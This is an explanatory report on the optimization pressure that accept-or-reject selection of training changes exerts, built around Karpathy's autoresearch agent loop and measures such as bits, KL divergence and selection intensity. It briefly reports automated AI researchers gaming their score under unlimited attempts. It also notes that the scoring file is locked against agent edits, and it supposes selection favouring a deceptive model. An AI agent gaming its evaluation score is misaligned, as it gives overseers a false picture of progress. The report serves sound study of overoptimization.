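# How much optimization pressure accept-or-reject selection of training changes exerts across model generations

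## How a training change gets accepted

Developers improve AI models largely by trial. They change how a model trains, run the training, measure the result, and keep the change if the measurement has improved. The next trial starts from the improved version. Engineers have long done this by hand. Since early 2026, AI agents (language models that write and run code with little supervision) have done it too, sometimes for hundreds of trials without a person stepping in.

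A model's *recipe* is everything that determines a training run: the code, the mix of data, the objective, and numerical settings, or hyperparameters, such as how much text the model processes per step. A *candidate change* is one proposed edit to the recipe, tested in a training run. In *accept-or-reject selection*, a person or a script keeps the candidate if its measured score beats that of the current recipe or rival candidates, and discards it otherwise.

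### One pass of the loop

The best-known public example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small program released in March 2026. It has three main files. The first contains the training code for a small language model, and an agent may change anything in it. The second prepares the data and computes the score. The agent may not edit this file, since otherwise the easiest way to improve the score would be to change the scoring. A human writes the plain-language instructions in the third.

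In each pass, the agent reads the current code and the log of earlier attempts, then makes an edit. It trains the model from scratch for five minutes on a single graphics processor, and the locked file computes the score. If the score is better, the agent saves the edit, and the next pass starts from the edited code. If the score is worse or the run crashes, the agent restores the old code and tries something else. The agent completes about twelve passes an hour, or a hundred in a night.

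The tutorial *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* puts the rule in symbols. Write $c_t$ for the code before pass $t$, $c'_t$ for the same code with the agent's edit, and $J$ for the score, where lower is better. Then

$$c_{t+1} = \begin{cases} c'_t & \text{if } J(c'_t) < J(c_t) - \varepsilon \\ c_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. In autoresearch it is effectively zero, although the written instructions tell the agent not to keep tiny gains that make the code ugly.

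The score is *validation bits per byte*, the model's average prediction error per byte of text it did not train on. The locked file computes it by adding up the model's prediction error over about 21 million tokens (word fragments) and dividing by the number of bytes they occupy. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps scores comparable if the agent changes how many distinct tokens the model uses.

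According to the tutorial, the agent ran 126 experiments in about ten and a half hours during one overnight session on this set-up. It kept 23 changes and discarded 102, and one run crashed. The score fell by just under 3%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697. The changes kept in such sessions are mostly routine. In a log of 83 experiments reproduced by Garry's List, the 15 kept changes included halving the amount of text per training step, adding a ninth layer, and raising one learning rate from 0.6 to 0.8.

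### The 700 experiments

The figures that made autoresearch famous come from a longer run. In *The Karpathy Loop*, Kahn (2026) reported that Karpathy left an agent running for two days, and that it conducted 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. VentureBeat gave the same counts as approximate. Both were relaying Karpathy's posts on X. His autoresearch documentation does not give the counts, but the *Leaderboard* log he keeps for nanochat, a sister project, confirms the experiment and its result. According to the log, a "private version" of autoresearch worked on a 12-layer model, and its changes carried over to a 24-layer one. The time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

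The well-known counts come from a slightly different experiment than the public design describes. The public version defaults to 8 layers and one processor, and at five minutes each, 700 runs would take it 58 hours, somewhat more than two days. The agent may also have kept more than 20 edits. VentureBeat describes the 20 as improvements that added to one another and transferred to larger models, which suggests that someone checked them afterwards.

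Taken at face value, the numbers mean about 3% of candidates were kept, compared with 18% in the overnight session. Karpathy had thought the 12-layer project was already well tuned. That would explain some of the difference, because good edits are rarer once a person has found the easy ones.

### The score and what it stands for

Selection acts on a measured score, called the *proxy*. The proxy is meant to track a property that people want, such as real usefulness or honesty, called the *target*. In Karpathy's case, the proxy is bits per byte on a model trained for five minutes, and the fairly modest target is recipes that also train larger models well.

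Even here, a change that improves the proxy can make the target model worse. In the log of 83 experiments, the agent's first kept change halved the amount of text per training step from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000, which allowed more steps in the five-minute run. Karpathy's 26-layer model did better when he doubled the same setting to about a million tokens, and copying the agent's change to it would have made it worse. He handled the difference with a formula that sets the value according to the model's depth.

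The changes from the two-day run fared much better. Karpathy trained the 24-layer model for less time than before, stopping where its validation score roughly matched the previous record. He also checked it on CORE, a combined score over 22 language tests, and found that the average across repeated runs had risen from 0.257 to 0.269. CORE should not have risen if the agent had merely fitted the quirks of its 12-layer proxy, so this is decent evidence that the gains were real. However, CORE and bits per byte both measure a language model's capability and would not detect a change in, say, its honesty.

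Proxies are also noisy. Karpathy once trained an unchanged recipe seven times, and the CORE scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Four of the seven runs cleared the 0.2565 bar for a leaderboard entry. He reports that bits per byte is a steadier measure, but with a margin of zero and one run per candidate, some changes will still pass by luck. A brief warm-up phase at the start of training helped in one autoresearch session but not in a later one.

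### Generations and lineages

Each time the agent keeps an edit, the next candidate builds on it. A *generation* is one round of selection whose winner becomes the starting point of the next round. A *lineage* is a chain of recipes or models, each built from the one accepted before it. The overnight session had 23 generations, averaging five or six candidates each. The two-day run had about 20, with around 35 candidates each.

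People produce lineages too. In *nanochat*, Karpathy (2025) describes how he often changes something in the code, retrains a 12-layer model for about five minutes and sees whether the change helped. This is autoresearch with a person in the agent's place. On the project's leaderboard, the record time to reach GPT-2's level fell from 3.04 hours in January 2026 to 2.91, 2.76, 2.02 and, with the agent's changes, 1.80 in March. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests using the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar public contest, to compare agents' contributions with human progress over time.

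A list of records leaves out most of the failures. The drop from 2.76 to 2.02 hours came mainly from a new dataset, and Karpathy says he had tried many times to replace the old one, always with negative results. The strength of selection depends on how many changes were rejected as well as how many were accepted, but people seldom count the rejected ones outside automated logs.

### Other ways to push on a score

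*Best-of-N sampling* is the simplest method related to this loop. A developer draws N outputs from a model, perhaps 16 answers to the same question, scores each one with the proxy and keeps the highest. The model does not change, the draws are independent, and the result can be no better than the best of them. In autoresearch, each edit builds on the earlier edits that were accepted, and the agent accepts the first candidate that beats the current recipe instead of comparing a whole batch. Versions that run many experiments in parallel and keep the winner come closer to best-of-N. The tutorial mentions one that ran about 910 experiments in eight hours on 16 processors.

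Neural networks ordinarily learn by *gradient descent*. A network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a formula called the loss measures its error on the training data. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss. It moves all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats this thousands of times. Every autoresearch experiment includes a full run of gradient descent on the training text. Selection happens outside that run and uses different text. Because selection only compares two scores, it can act on things that have no usable gradient, such as hours of training time or the number of test questions answered correctly.

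In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The method samples and scores outputs, as best-of-N does, but it also changes the model, so the next batch of samples comes from a model already adjusted towards higher reward. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because models under strong optimization pressure tend to produce bad outputs that score well.

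That habit is a case of *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularized the idea as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is what this report calls the proxy.) A user raised the same concern with Karpathy within days of autoresearch's release, asking whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set, VentureBeat reported. Automated loops have since produced clearer failures. Anthropic found that letting its automated researchers submit unlimited attempts for scoring made their gaming of the score worse. Goodhart's law implies that optimizing a proxy tends to make it a worse measure, but it doesn't establish whether 700 experiments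 exert a lot of pressure or very little.

### The small loop and the large loop

The loop described so far runs inside one project, where the agent makes many kept edits to a recipe but does not change itself. Kahn stresses that in autoresearch the agent tunes a different and much smaller model, not itself. Critics told Karpathy that automated tuning of this kind was years old. He replied that the older methods were far weaker because they lacked a language model that could write arbitrary code and learn from previous experiments.

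In the large loop, each finished model helps to build its successor. A generation here is a whole released model, which can contain the accepted changes from many small-loop generations. Unlike in autoresearch, the proposer also changes from one generation to the next, so a flaw that selection has left in one model could in principle affect which changes that model suggests for its successor, or how it judges them.

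Laboratories combine the two loops when they develop their main models. Karpathy expects all the leading laboratories to have swarms of agents tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger scales. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a broadly similar process, in which researchers design improvements, test them at scale and integrate the winning ideas into a core training run. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. The company links this to its coding agents but notes that it also had far more computing power. People still judged which ideas and results to pursue.

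Agents' share of the work is growing quickly. In November a follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents independently completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Infobae's account of the findings, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), noted that some of that rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over. Infobae also described agents' role in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), which bears more directly on the large loop. The researchers responsible for pretraining GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher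 said their main idea had begun to work well only after Codex suggested a modification.

The large loop is therefore already running, and people make most of the acceptance decisions. In both loops, how much optimization pressure does accept-or-reject selection put on the score, compared with best-of-N sampling or training directly against the score? Does the damage from that pressure add up when each generation starts from the previous generation's winner?

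## What optimization pressure means and how to measure it

"Optimization pressure" can mean the effort that goes into raising a score, or how far the result moves because of that effort. For example, an agent could run 700 experiments on a recipe with no improvements left in it without moving the result at all. Bits of selection, KL divergence, selection intensity and proxy gain cover most of what people mean by the phrase, but which of two processes exerted more pressure often depends on which of these quantities is used.

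### Bits of selection

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one candidate out of N therefore carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, which is 1 bit for two candidates and 10 for 1,024. A decision to keep or discard a single candidate carries at most one bit, and less if the outcome is predictable. If a fraction $p$ of candidates pass, each decision carries at most

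$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits.}$$

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a general measure of optimization. It takes the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached, then calculates the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), reaching the second-best of eight outcomes is worth 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. That post also replaces counting with a default probability distribution, so the bits measure how unlikely an outcome at least this good would be without optimization.

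The bit count depends only on how the candidates rank, so choosing the best of eight recipes counts as three bits even if all eight score almost the same. The information in a decision may also have nothing to do with the score. If a script accepted candidates by flipping a coin, each decision would carry one bit, the maximum for an accept-or-reject choice, but would put no pressure on the score. The bit count is therefore an upper limit on selection, and the actual selection can be much weaker.

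### Autoresearch in bits

Karpathy's agent kept 20 of 700 candidates, or one in 35. At that rate each decision carries about 0.19 bits on average, so all 700 carry at most about 131 bits, roughly the storage needed for 16 characters of plain text. The 20 acceptances contribute about 5.1 bits each, or 103 in total, and the 680 rejections contribute the other 28.

If the agent kept more than 20 edits, the ceiling is higher. If it kept 18% of them, as in the overnight session, the ceiling would be about 480 bits. No accept-or-reject rule could get more than 700 bits out of 700 candidates.

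The validation text could have contributed more than those 131 bits to the final code, because the agent reads each edit's numerical score as well as whether it passed. The overnight session's improvement spanned 282 steps of 0.0001. A score within that range can carry up to 8 bits, about forty times as much as the average keep-or-discard decision in the longer run. Over 700 experiments, the scores could carry some 5,700 bits. Much of that would be noise, but a score that narrowly fails still gives the agent a reason to try a variant of the edit.

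dr s (2023) also found, in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, that a single observed bit can let an agent achieve arbitrarily many bits of optimization in a toy model where it acts on a tape of bits. For autoresearch, the analogue would be a single score that shows the agent which of two lines of work is promising, after which it can apply everything it knows about that line.

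The other large omission is the agent's knowledge. Its edits are far from random, and hardly any of them crash. Someone typing 30 characters at random on a 95-character keyboard would produce one particular edit with a probability of 1 in $95^{30}$, which corresponds to 197 bits. Measured against random typing, one short edit could therefore account for more bits than all 700 decisions. Yudkowsky noticed the same problem in how people judge difficulty. They give little credit for "obvious" solutions because they take a base level of intelligence for granted.

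The agent's own proposals are the sensible baseline for measuring what selection adds. The baseline was simpler for older automated tuning, which Kahn says tended to rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms. Karpathy's agent has internet access and instructions to lower the score, so its proposals are biased towards the proxy before any selection happens, and the 131 bits don't include that bias.

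### KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Let $P$ be the distribution before optimization and $Q$ the distribution after it. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\ln \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right].$$

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) treats the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original as the amount of optimization done. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. When a procedure draws samples until one falls within some subset, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's original probability. Accepting only the top 1% therefore gives a divergence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

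Best-of-N sampling costs a little less than $\ln N$. To see why, give each sample a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of the original distribution that scores below it. Ranks start out uniform. The highest of N independent ranks has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The subtracted term, which is almost one nat for large N, arises because the best of N samples often falls outside the top $1/N$ of the distribution.

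| N | Most bits the choice can carry | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.40 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.62 | 5.22 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.91 | 8.52 |

Growth is slow. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples, which is why OpenAI considers the method suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

### When the formula overstates the divergence

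Researchers long used $\ln N - (N-1)/N$ as the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound.

The derivation above treats every sample as distinct, but a language model has a finite set of possible answers. Each answer occupies an interval of the rank scale, from $a$ to $b$, whose width equals the answer's probability. Best-of-N returns that answer with probability $b^N - a^N$. The density $Nu^{N-1}$ rises across the interval, and the formula counts this rise as divergence, even though every point in the interval is the same answer and the rise doesn't affect the output. For each answer, the formula therefore overstates the divergence by $b^N - a^N$ times the KL divergence between the density within the interval and a uniform one. Since KL divergence is never negative, the true value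 cannot exceed the formula's.

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) obtained the bound by a more general route, using the *data processing inequality*, which guarantees that applying the same operation to two distributions cannot move them further apart. Here the operation merges all the ranks that belong to one answer.

The bound is looser when the same answer is likely to be sampled more than once. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the bound overstates the divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, which is negligible for most long answers because they rarely repeat. The overstatement becomes significant when N is large enough for the best answer to appear many times. For a fair coin with heads preferred, the divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.91 at N = 1,000 and keeps growing with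 N. Beirami and colleagues found the formula already loose at around 20 samples for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

The same thing can happen with recipes, because an agent may keep proposing the same edits. If one proposal in ten is the same edit, and that edit is the best available, choosing the best of 100 proposals moves the distribution over recipes by only about $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, instead of 3.62.

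Autoresearch, however, accepts the first candidate that clears a bar. Beirami and colleagues also analysed this rule, for a fixed bar and independent samples, and found a divergence of $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the probability of clearing the bar. If $w$ is one in 35, the divergence is 3.56 nats per acceptance, compared with 2.58 for best-of-35. Both rules use 35 candidates on average. By their formulas, the candidate that clears the bar would beat a fresh one 98.6% of the time, and the best of 35 would do so at most 97.2% of the time. So for the same average number of experiments, the accept-or-reject rule selects slightly more strongly and moves the distribution considerably further. These figures are only approximate for autoresearch, because the bar rises after every acceptance and the agent learns from earlier experiments.

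### Hard cases for KL

If a model makes 100 choices between two equally likely synonyms per answer, and someone adjusts it to always take the first synonym of each pair, the divergence is $100\ln 2$, or 69 nats per answer. This is far more than best-of-1,000 produces, yet the adjustment changes neither the usefulness of the answers nor any score that does not depend on synonyms.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a user's files in one task out of a million, and a change to its training raises this to one in a thousand. The divergence is about 0.006 nats per task, roughly a thirtieth of the figure for best-of-2. At a million tasks a day, a thousand users would lose their files each day instead of one. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks would probably not detect the change either.

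Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make both points in general terms in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Their experiments gave them a practical reason too, since reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N. Within any one method, though, KL gave clean and predictable trends.

A large KL divergence allows a large gain in expected score but does not guarantee one. Mroueh showed that the expected gain can grow no faster than the square root of the divergence, provided that extreme scores are about as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer. For normally distributed scores, the maximum gain is $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ standard deviations. Best-of-100 gains 2.5 standard deviations out of a possible 2.7, while the synonym change gains zero out of a possible gain of almost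 12.

The difference between methods is smaller in idealised training. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, compared best-of-N with the distribution that maximises reward within a fixed KL budget. They proved that, for a reward that adds up over the text, the per-token divergence between the two shrinks to zero as outputs get longer, if N grows exponentially with length. Actual reinforcement learning falls short of this optimum because it also uses some of its KL budget on changes that don't increase the reward.

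Even for a perfect optimizer, KL in one direction does not settle the gain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the best achievable gain depends on the sum of the divergences in both directions, from old to new and from new to old. If $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty in training, the optimal $Q$ is proportional to $P e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. Taking logarithms and averaging under each distribution gives

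$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] - \mathbb{E}_P[r] = \beta\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)\right].$$

This does not carry over to a hard accept-or-reject rule. Rejected candidates have probability zero after selection, which makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ infinite even when the gain is small.

### Selection intensity

Animal and plant breeders have a more direct way of describing how strict a choice is. *Selection intensity* is the number of standard deviations by which the selected candidate is expected to exceed the candidates' average:

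$$i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{score of the selected candidate}] - \text{mean score}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}.$$

Selection intensity is 2.5 for the best of 100 candidates when scores are normally distributed. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of the candidates' scores gives the expected change in score, which a count of bits does not give directly. Selection intensity also has no units, so one can compare a round of selection on bits per byte with a round on exam questions.

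Noise makes optimization pressure hard to measure. Suppose a developer mistook Karpathy's seven runs of one unchanged recipe for seven candidates and chose the best. The selection would have an intensity of about 1.35 and carry up to 2.8 bits, but the improvement the developer recorded would not exist. KL divergence over recipes is correctly zero, because only one recipe was available. The best-of-N formula would give an upper bound of 1.09 nats for N = 7, which is another example of how loose that bound can be.

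### Proxy gain

*Proxy gain* is how much the measured score improved. In the overnight session it was 0.0282 bits per byte. Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as an alternative to KL because every method directly tries to raise it. In their data, best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores.

The size of an improvement is a poor measure of how much selection produced it, because easy improvements take little selection to find. On Karpathy's leaderboard, the improvement that came mainly from a new dataset cut training time by 27%, while the agent's 700 experiments cut it by 11%. Kahn also reports that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on a model trained on company data and got a 19% performance gain from 37 experiments. Thirty-seven keep-or-discard decisions carry at most 37 bits of information.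 Lütke's gain was on a different measure, and his run probably started from a less polished recipe, so the percentages do not show that his run was more effective.

Proxy gain also does not distinguish a better model from a better-exploited test, which is why autoresearch locks its scoring file.

### Recipes and answers

A selection step affects two distributions. The distribution over recipes gives the probability that each possible edit is the one that enters the lineage. The distribution over answers gives the probability of each possible reply from the trained model to a prompt. KL divergence is well defined for both, and confusing them can make selection look thousands of times weaker or stronger than it is.

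If half of an agent's candidate recipes train a model on English text and half on French, and the score favours French, then choosing French takes one bit of selection. But an English model would almost never produce the French model's answers, so the two models' log-probabilities for a single paragraph of French could differ by hundreds of nats.

Real models show the same mismatch with less drastic changes. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated the divergence between pairs of language models from the probabilities each assigned to 10,000 texts averaging 972 bytes. The median divergence between training runs that differed only in their random seed was 0.12 bits per byte, or about 80 nats over a text of average length. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) moved the median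 model by 0.40 bits per byte, or about 270 nats. Storing a model's weights at 8-bit precision, which developers do to save memory, moved the median model by 0.44 bits per byte, or nearly 300 nats.

These figures are approximations, and the texts came from a training corpus instead of from the models' own answers, but the orders of magnitude are still striking. A choice between two random seeds carries at most one bit of information, yet it can move the model's behaviour by about 80 nats per text. To move answers by 270 nats with best-of-N, a developer would have to draw about $10^{117}$ answers.

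So the 131 bits of autoresearch do not limit how much the final model's answers can differ from the original's. A large difference would not prove that selection was strong either, because a new random seed produces one without any selection.

The bits of selection applied to a recipe do limit how much more likely selection makes any given kind of recipe. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the agent's proposals would produce a model that deceives its users. The best of N independent proposals can have this flaw only if at least one of the N has it, so the probability is at most N in 10,000. If selection instead uses a fixed bar that one candidate in 35 clears, it makes the flaw at most 35 times as likely, so the accepted recipe has the flaw with a probability of at most 0.35%. These limits hold however strongly the score favours deception and however many nats separate the deceptive model's answers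 from the honest one's.

The guarantee covers a single round and depends on what the agent proposes. If a third of its proposals had the flaw, a 35-fold limit would still allow every accepted proposal to have it.

### Which measure to use

Bits are the natural measure of how much a loop could have learned about its test set, provided the count includes every score the agent reads. KL over recipes, or the corresponding multiplier, suits questions about rare and dangerous properties because it bounds how much one round can raise their probability.

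Selection intensity is better than the other two measures for comparing how strict two rounds of selection are. It needs a correction if much of the spread between candidates is due to luck, which can be checked by running the same recipe several times. KL over answers works well for tracking one method as it optimizes harder from a fixed starting model, which is how most overoptimization experiments use it.

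None of these measures puts accept-or-reject selection, best-of-N sampling and gradient training on one scale. Proxy gain comes closest, since all three methods can act on the same score. To compare them fairly, developers can start from the same model, raise the proxy by the same amount with each method, and measure how much the target improves. They should measure the proxy gain again on a fresh run before comparing, because the score that got a candidate accepted is likely to include some luck.

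## What picking the best of N candidates does in one round

Suppose a developer tests N independent candidate changes and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores are normally distributed and contain no measurement error, the expected gain over the average candidate depends only on N and $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the scores.

### The expected gain

The winner scores below a given level only if all N candidates do. Measure scores in standard deviations from the candidates' average, and write $\Phi(x)$ for the probability that one candidate scores below $x$ and $\varphi(x)$ for the corresponding density. The winner then scores below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^N$. Differentiating this gives the winner's density, and averaging over that density gives the selection intensity:

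$$i_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx.$$

If the candidates' values are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, picking the best of N gives an expected gain of $i_N\sigma$ over the average candidate, where $i_N$ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For two candidates, $i_N$ is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56. For larger N, it generally has to be computed numerically, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the approximation $(0.2069\ln\ln N + 0.942)^4$, which works well for N from 2 to 100 million.

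| N | Selection intensity | $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.09 | 6.44 |

The best score grows slowly with N because high scores quickly become rare. One candidate in 44 is more than two standard deviations above average, one in 741 is more than three above, and one in about 31,600 is more than four above. The best of N candidates tends to score near the level that one candidate in N exceeds. In a normal distribution, the fraction of candidates more than $x$ standard deviations above average shrinks roughly as $e^{-x^2/2}$, and setting this equal to $1/N$ gives $x = \sqrt{2\ln N}$.

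Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives the same expression as an upper limit that holds even if the candidates are not independent. For any positive number $s$, the average of $e^{s\max}$ cannot exceed the sum of the N separate averages of $e^{sX}$, which is $Ne^{s^2\sigma^2/2}$. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] \le \frac{\ln N}{s} + \frac{s\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best choice of $s$ turns the right-hand side into $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

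The expression overestimates the true value. At N = 500 it gives 3.53, while the true value is 3.04. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, recommend against using it unless N is "fantastically large". They suggest instead using the level that a fraction $0.56/N$ of candidates exceed, which gives 3.06.

If Karpathy's agent had tested its 700 candidates as a single batch, the selection intensity would have been about 3.14. Another 700 candidates would have added only 0.2.

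### When the current recipe competes

In accept-or-reject selection, the current recipe is an extra competitor, and the developer can always fall back on it. If a single candidate's effect on the score has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gain is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,X)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma).$$

When the average candidate is as good as the current recipe, this comes to $0.40\sigma$. Choosing the better of two random candidates gives more, $0.56\sigma$, because the current recipe's score is fixed, while a second random candidate can score above average.

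Most edits to a well-tuned recipe make it worse. If the average candidate is two standard deviations worse than the current recipe, the expected gain from one test is $0.0085\sigma$. A developer who tested ten such candidates and had to adopt the best would lose $0.46\sigma$ on average. If the developer could keep the current recipe instead, the average gain would be $0.08\sigma$, since about one batch in five contains an improvement. A batch of 100 would gain $0.52\sigma$. So when improvements are rare, testing ten times as many candidates can raise the gain more than sixfold. The gain grows slowly, as in the table, only once most batches contain an improvement.

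An accepted edit's gain over the average proposal can be much larger than its gain over the current recipe. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* gives the breeders' formula for a fixed bar, in which selection intensity is the height of the normal curve at the bar divided by the fraction of candidates that clear it. For a bar that one candidate in 35 clears, selection intensity is 2.29, compared with 2.11 for best-of-35. If the effects of the edits in Karpathy's two-day run had been normally distributed and his scores free of noise, the average edit would have been 1.90 standard deviations worse than the recipe it modified. The average accepted edit would have been 2.29 standard deviations better than the average proposal but only 0.39 better than the current recipe.

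For side effects, the relevant figure is 2.29, which measures how unusual the accepted edits are among everything the agent proposes. The 0.39 measures progress on the score. An agent working on a nearly finished recipe can therefore select strongly while making little visible progress.

### Noise and the winner's curse

A measured score combines a change's true effect on the proxy with luck, which can come from the random seed or the choice of test questions. The true effect is the average the proxy would show over many repeated measurements. The change's effect on the target may differ.

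Let $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviation of the true effects and $\sigma_E$ that of the noise, and suppose the two are independent and normal. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$, and the winner's expected gains over the average candidate are

$$\text{observed gain} = i_N\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}, \qquad \text{true gain} = i_N\,\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}}.$$

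The ratio of the second to the first is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates.

Suppose there are ten candidates, and their true effects and the measurement noise each have a standard deviation of one point. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41 points, so the winner is expected to score $1.54 \times 1.41 = 2.18$ points above average. Half of the variance in scores comes from true effects, so the expected true gain is half as large, 1.09 points. With perfect measurement, the measured and true gains would both be 1.54 points.

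Testing more candidates does not correct the exaggeration. With 1,000 candidates, the observed gain would be 4.58 points and the true gain still only half that, 2.29. Repeated measurements do reduce the exaggeration. If the developer runs each of the ten candidates four times and averages the results, the observed gain falls to 1.72 points and the true gain rises to 1.38. But those 40 runs could have tested 40 different candidates once each, for a true gain of 1.53 and an observed gain of 3.06. A developer who only wants the best recipe may therefore be right to test many candidates once each, as long as nobody takes the observed gain for the true one.

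Economists call this kind of overestimate the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in any choice among options based on their estimated values. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option tends to turn out worse than its estimate.

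Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the winner's score is, on average, at least as high as its true merit. The proof does not need a normal distribution. It compares the winner with the candidate that is truly best. The winner's score is at least as high as that candidate's, and its true merit is no higher, so the winner's score must exceed its merit by at least as much as the best candidate's score exceeds its own. The best candidate's excess is zero on average, so the winner's cannot be negative on average.

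The exaggeration is greatest when the candidates are equally good, because the choice then depends entirely on luck. With ten equal candidates, the winner's score is too high by 1.54 standard deviations of the noise on average. Real differences between candidates reduce the exaggeration. For three candidates spaced one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* their original article, which reported 0.22 because of an error in their simulation.

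Karpathy ran one unchanged recipe seven times, and the spread of the CORE scores suggests a standard deviation of about 0.006. A developer who tested ten identical recipes once each would expect the best to score 0.010 above average by chance. That is almost as large as the agent's real gain of 0.012, and the gain is credible only because Karpathy averaged repeated runs.

Small tests are noisier still. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied loops that improve a language model's instructions, with selection sets of 16 or 256 items and a separate test of 600. In one experiment, the model answered about 64% of items correctly with the starting instructions. At that accuracy, the standard deviation from the choice of items alone is about 12 percentage points with 16 items and 3 with 256. If four equally good sets of instructions were each tested on their own random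 items, the best score would overstate their accuracy by about the same amount.

### When an accepted change makes the proxy worse

If all candidates are equally noisy, the highest scorer is still the best bet, even though its score is too high. But in the ten-candidate example, the winner is truly worse than the average candidate one time in eleven. When true effects and noise are equally spread out, this probability is $1/(N+1)$ for N candidates, because the remaining uncertainty about the winner acts like one more random draw, and the winner is worse than average only if that draw exceeds all N scores. Beirami and colleagues derived the same fraction as the minimum probability that best-of-N fails to beat a fresh sample.

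Real tuning goes wrong about as often. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in roughly 10% of cases, the setting that looked best on validation data performed worse on new data than the default or the first setting tried. The two rates match so closely partly by luck, since the ratio of noise to real differences varies between tasks.

Accept-or-reject selection is more vulnerable to measurement noise when most candidates are harmful. Suppose the average candidate lowers the proxy by two points, true effects and noise each have a standard deviation of one point, and the developer knows the current recipe's score exactly. With an acceptance margin of zero, the developer would accept about 8% of candidates. Their average measured gain would be 0.64 points, but their true effect would be an average loss of 0.68 points. Over repeated rounds, the recipe would tend to get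 worse even though every accepted change had measured as an improvement.

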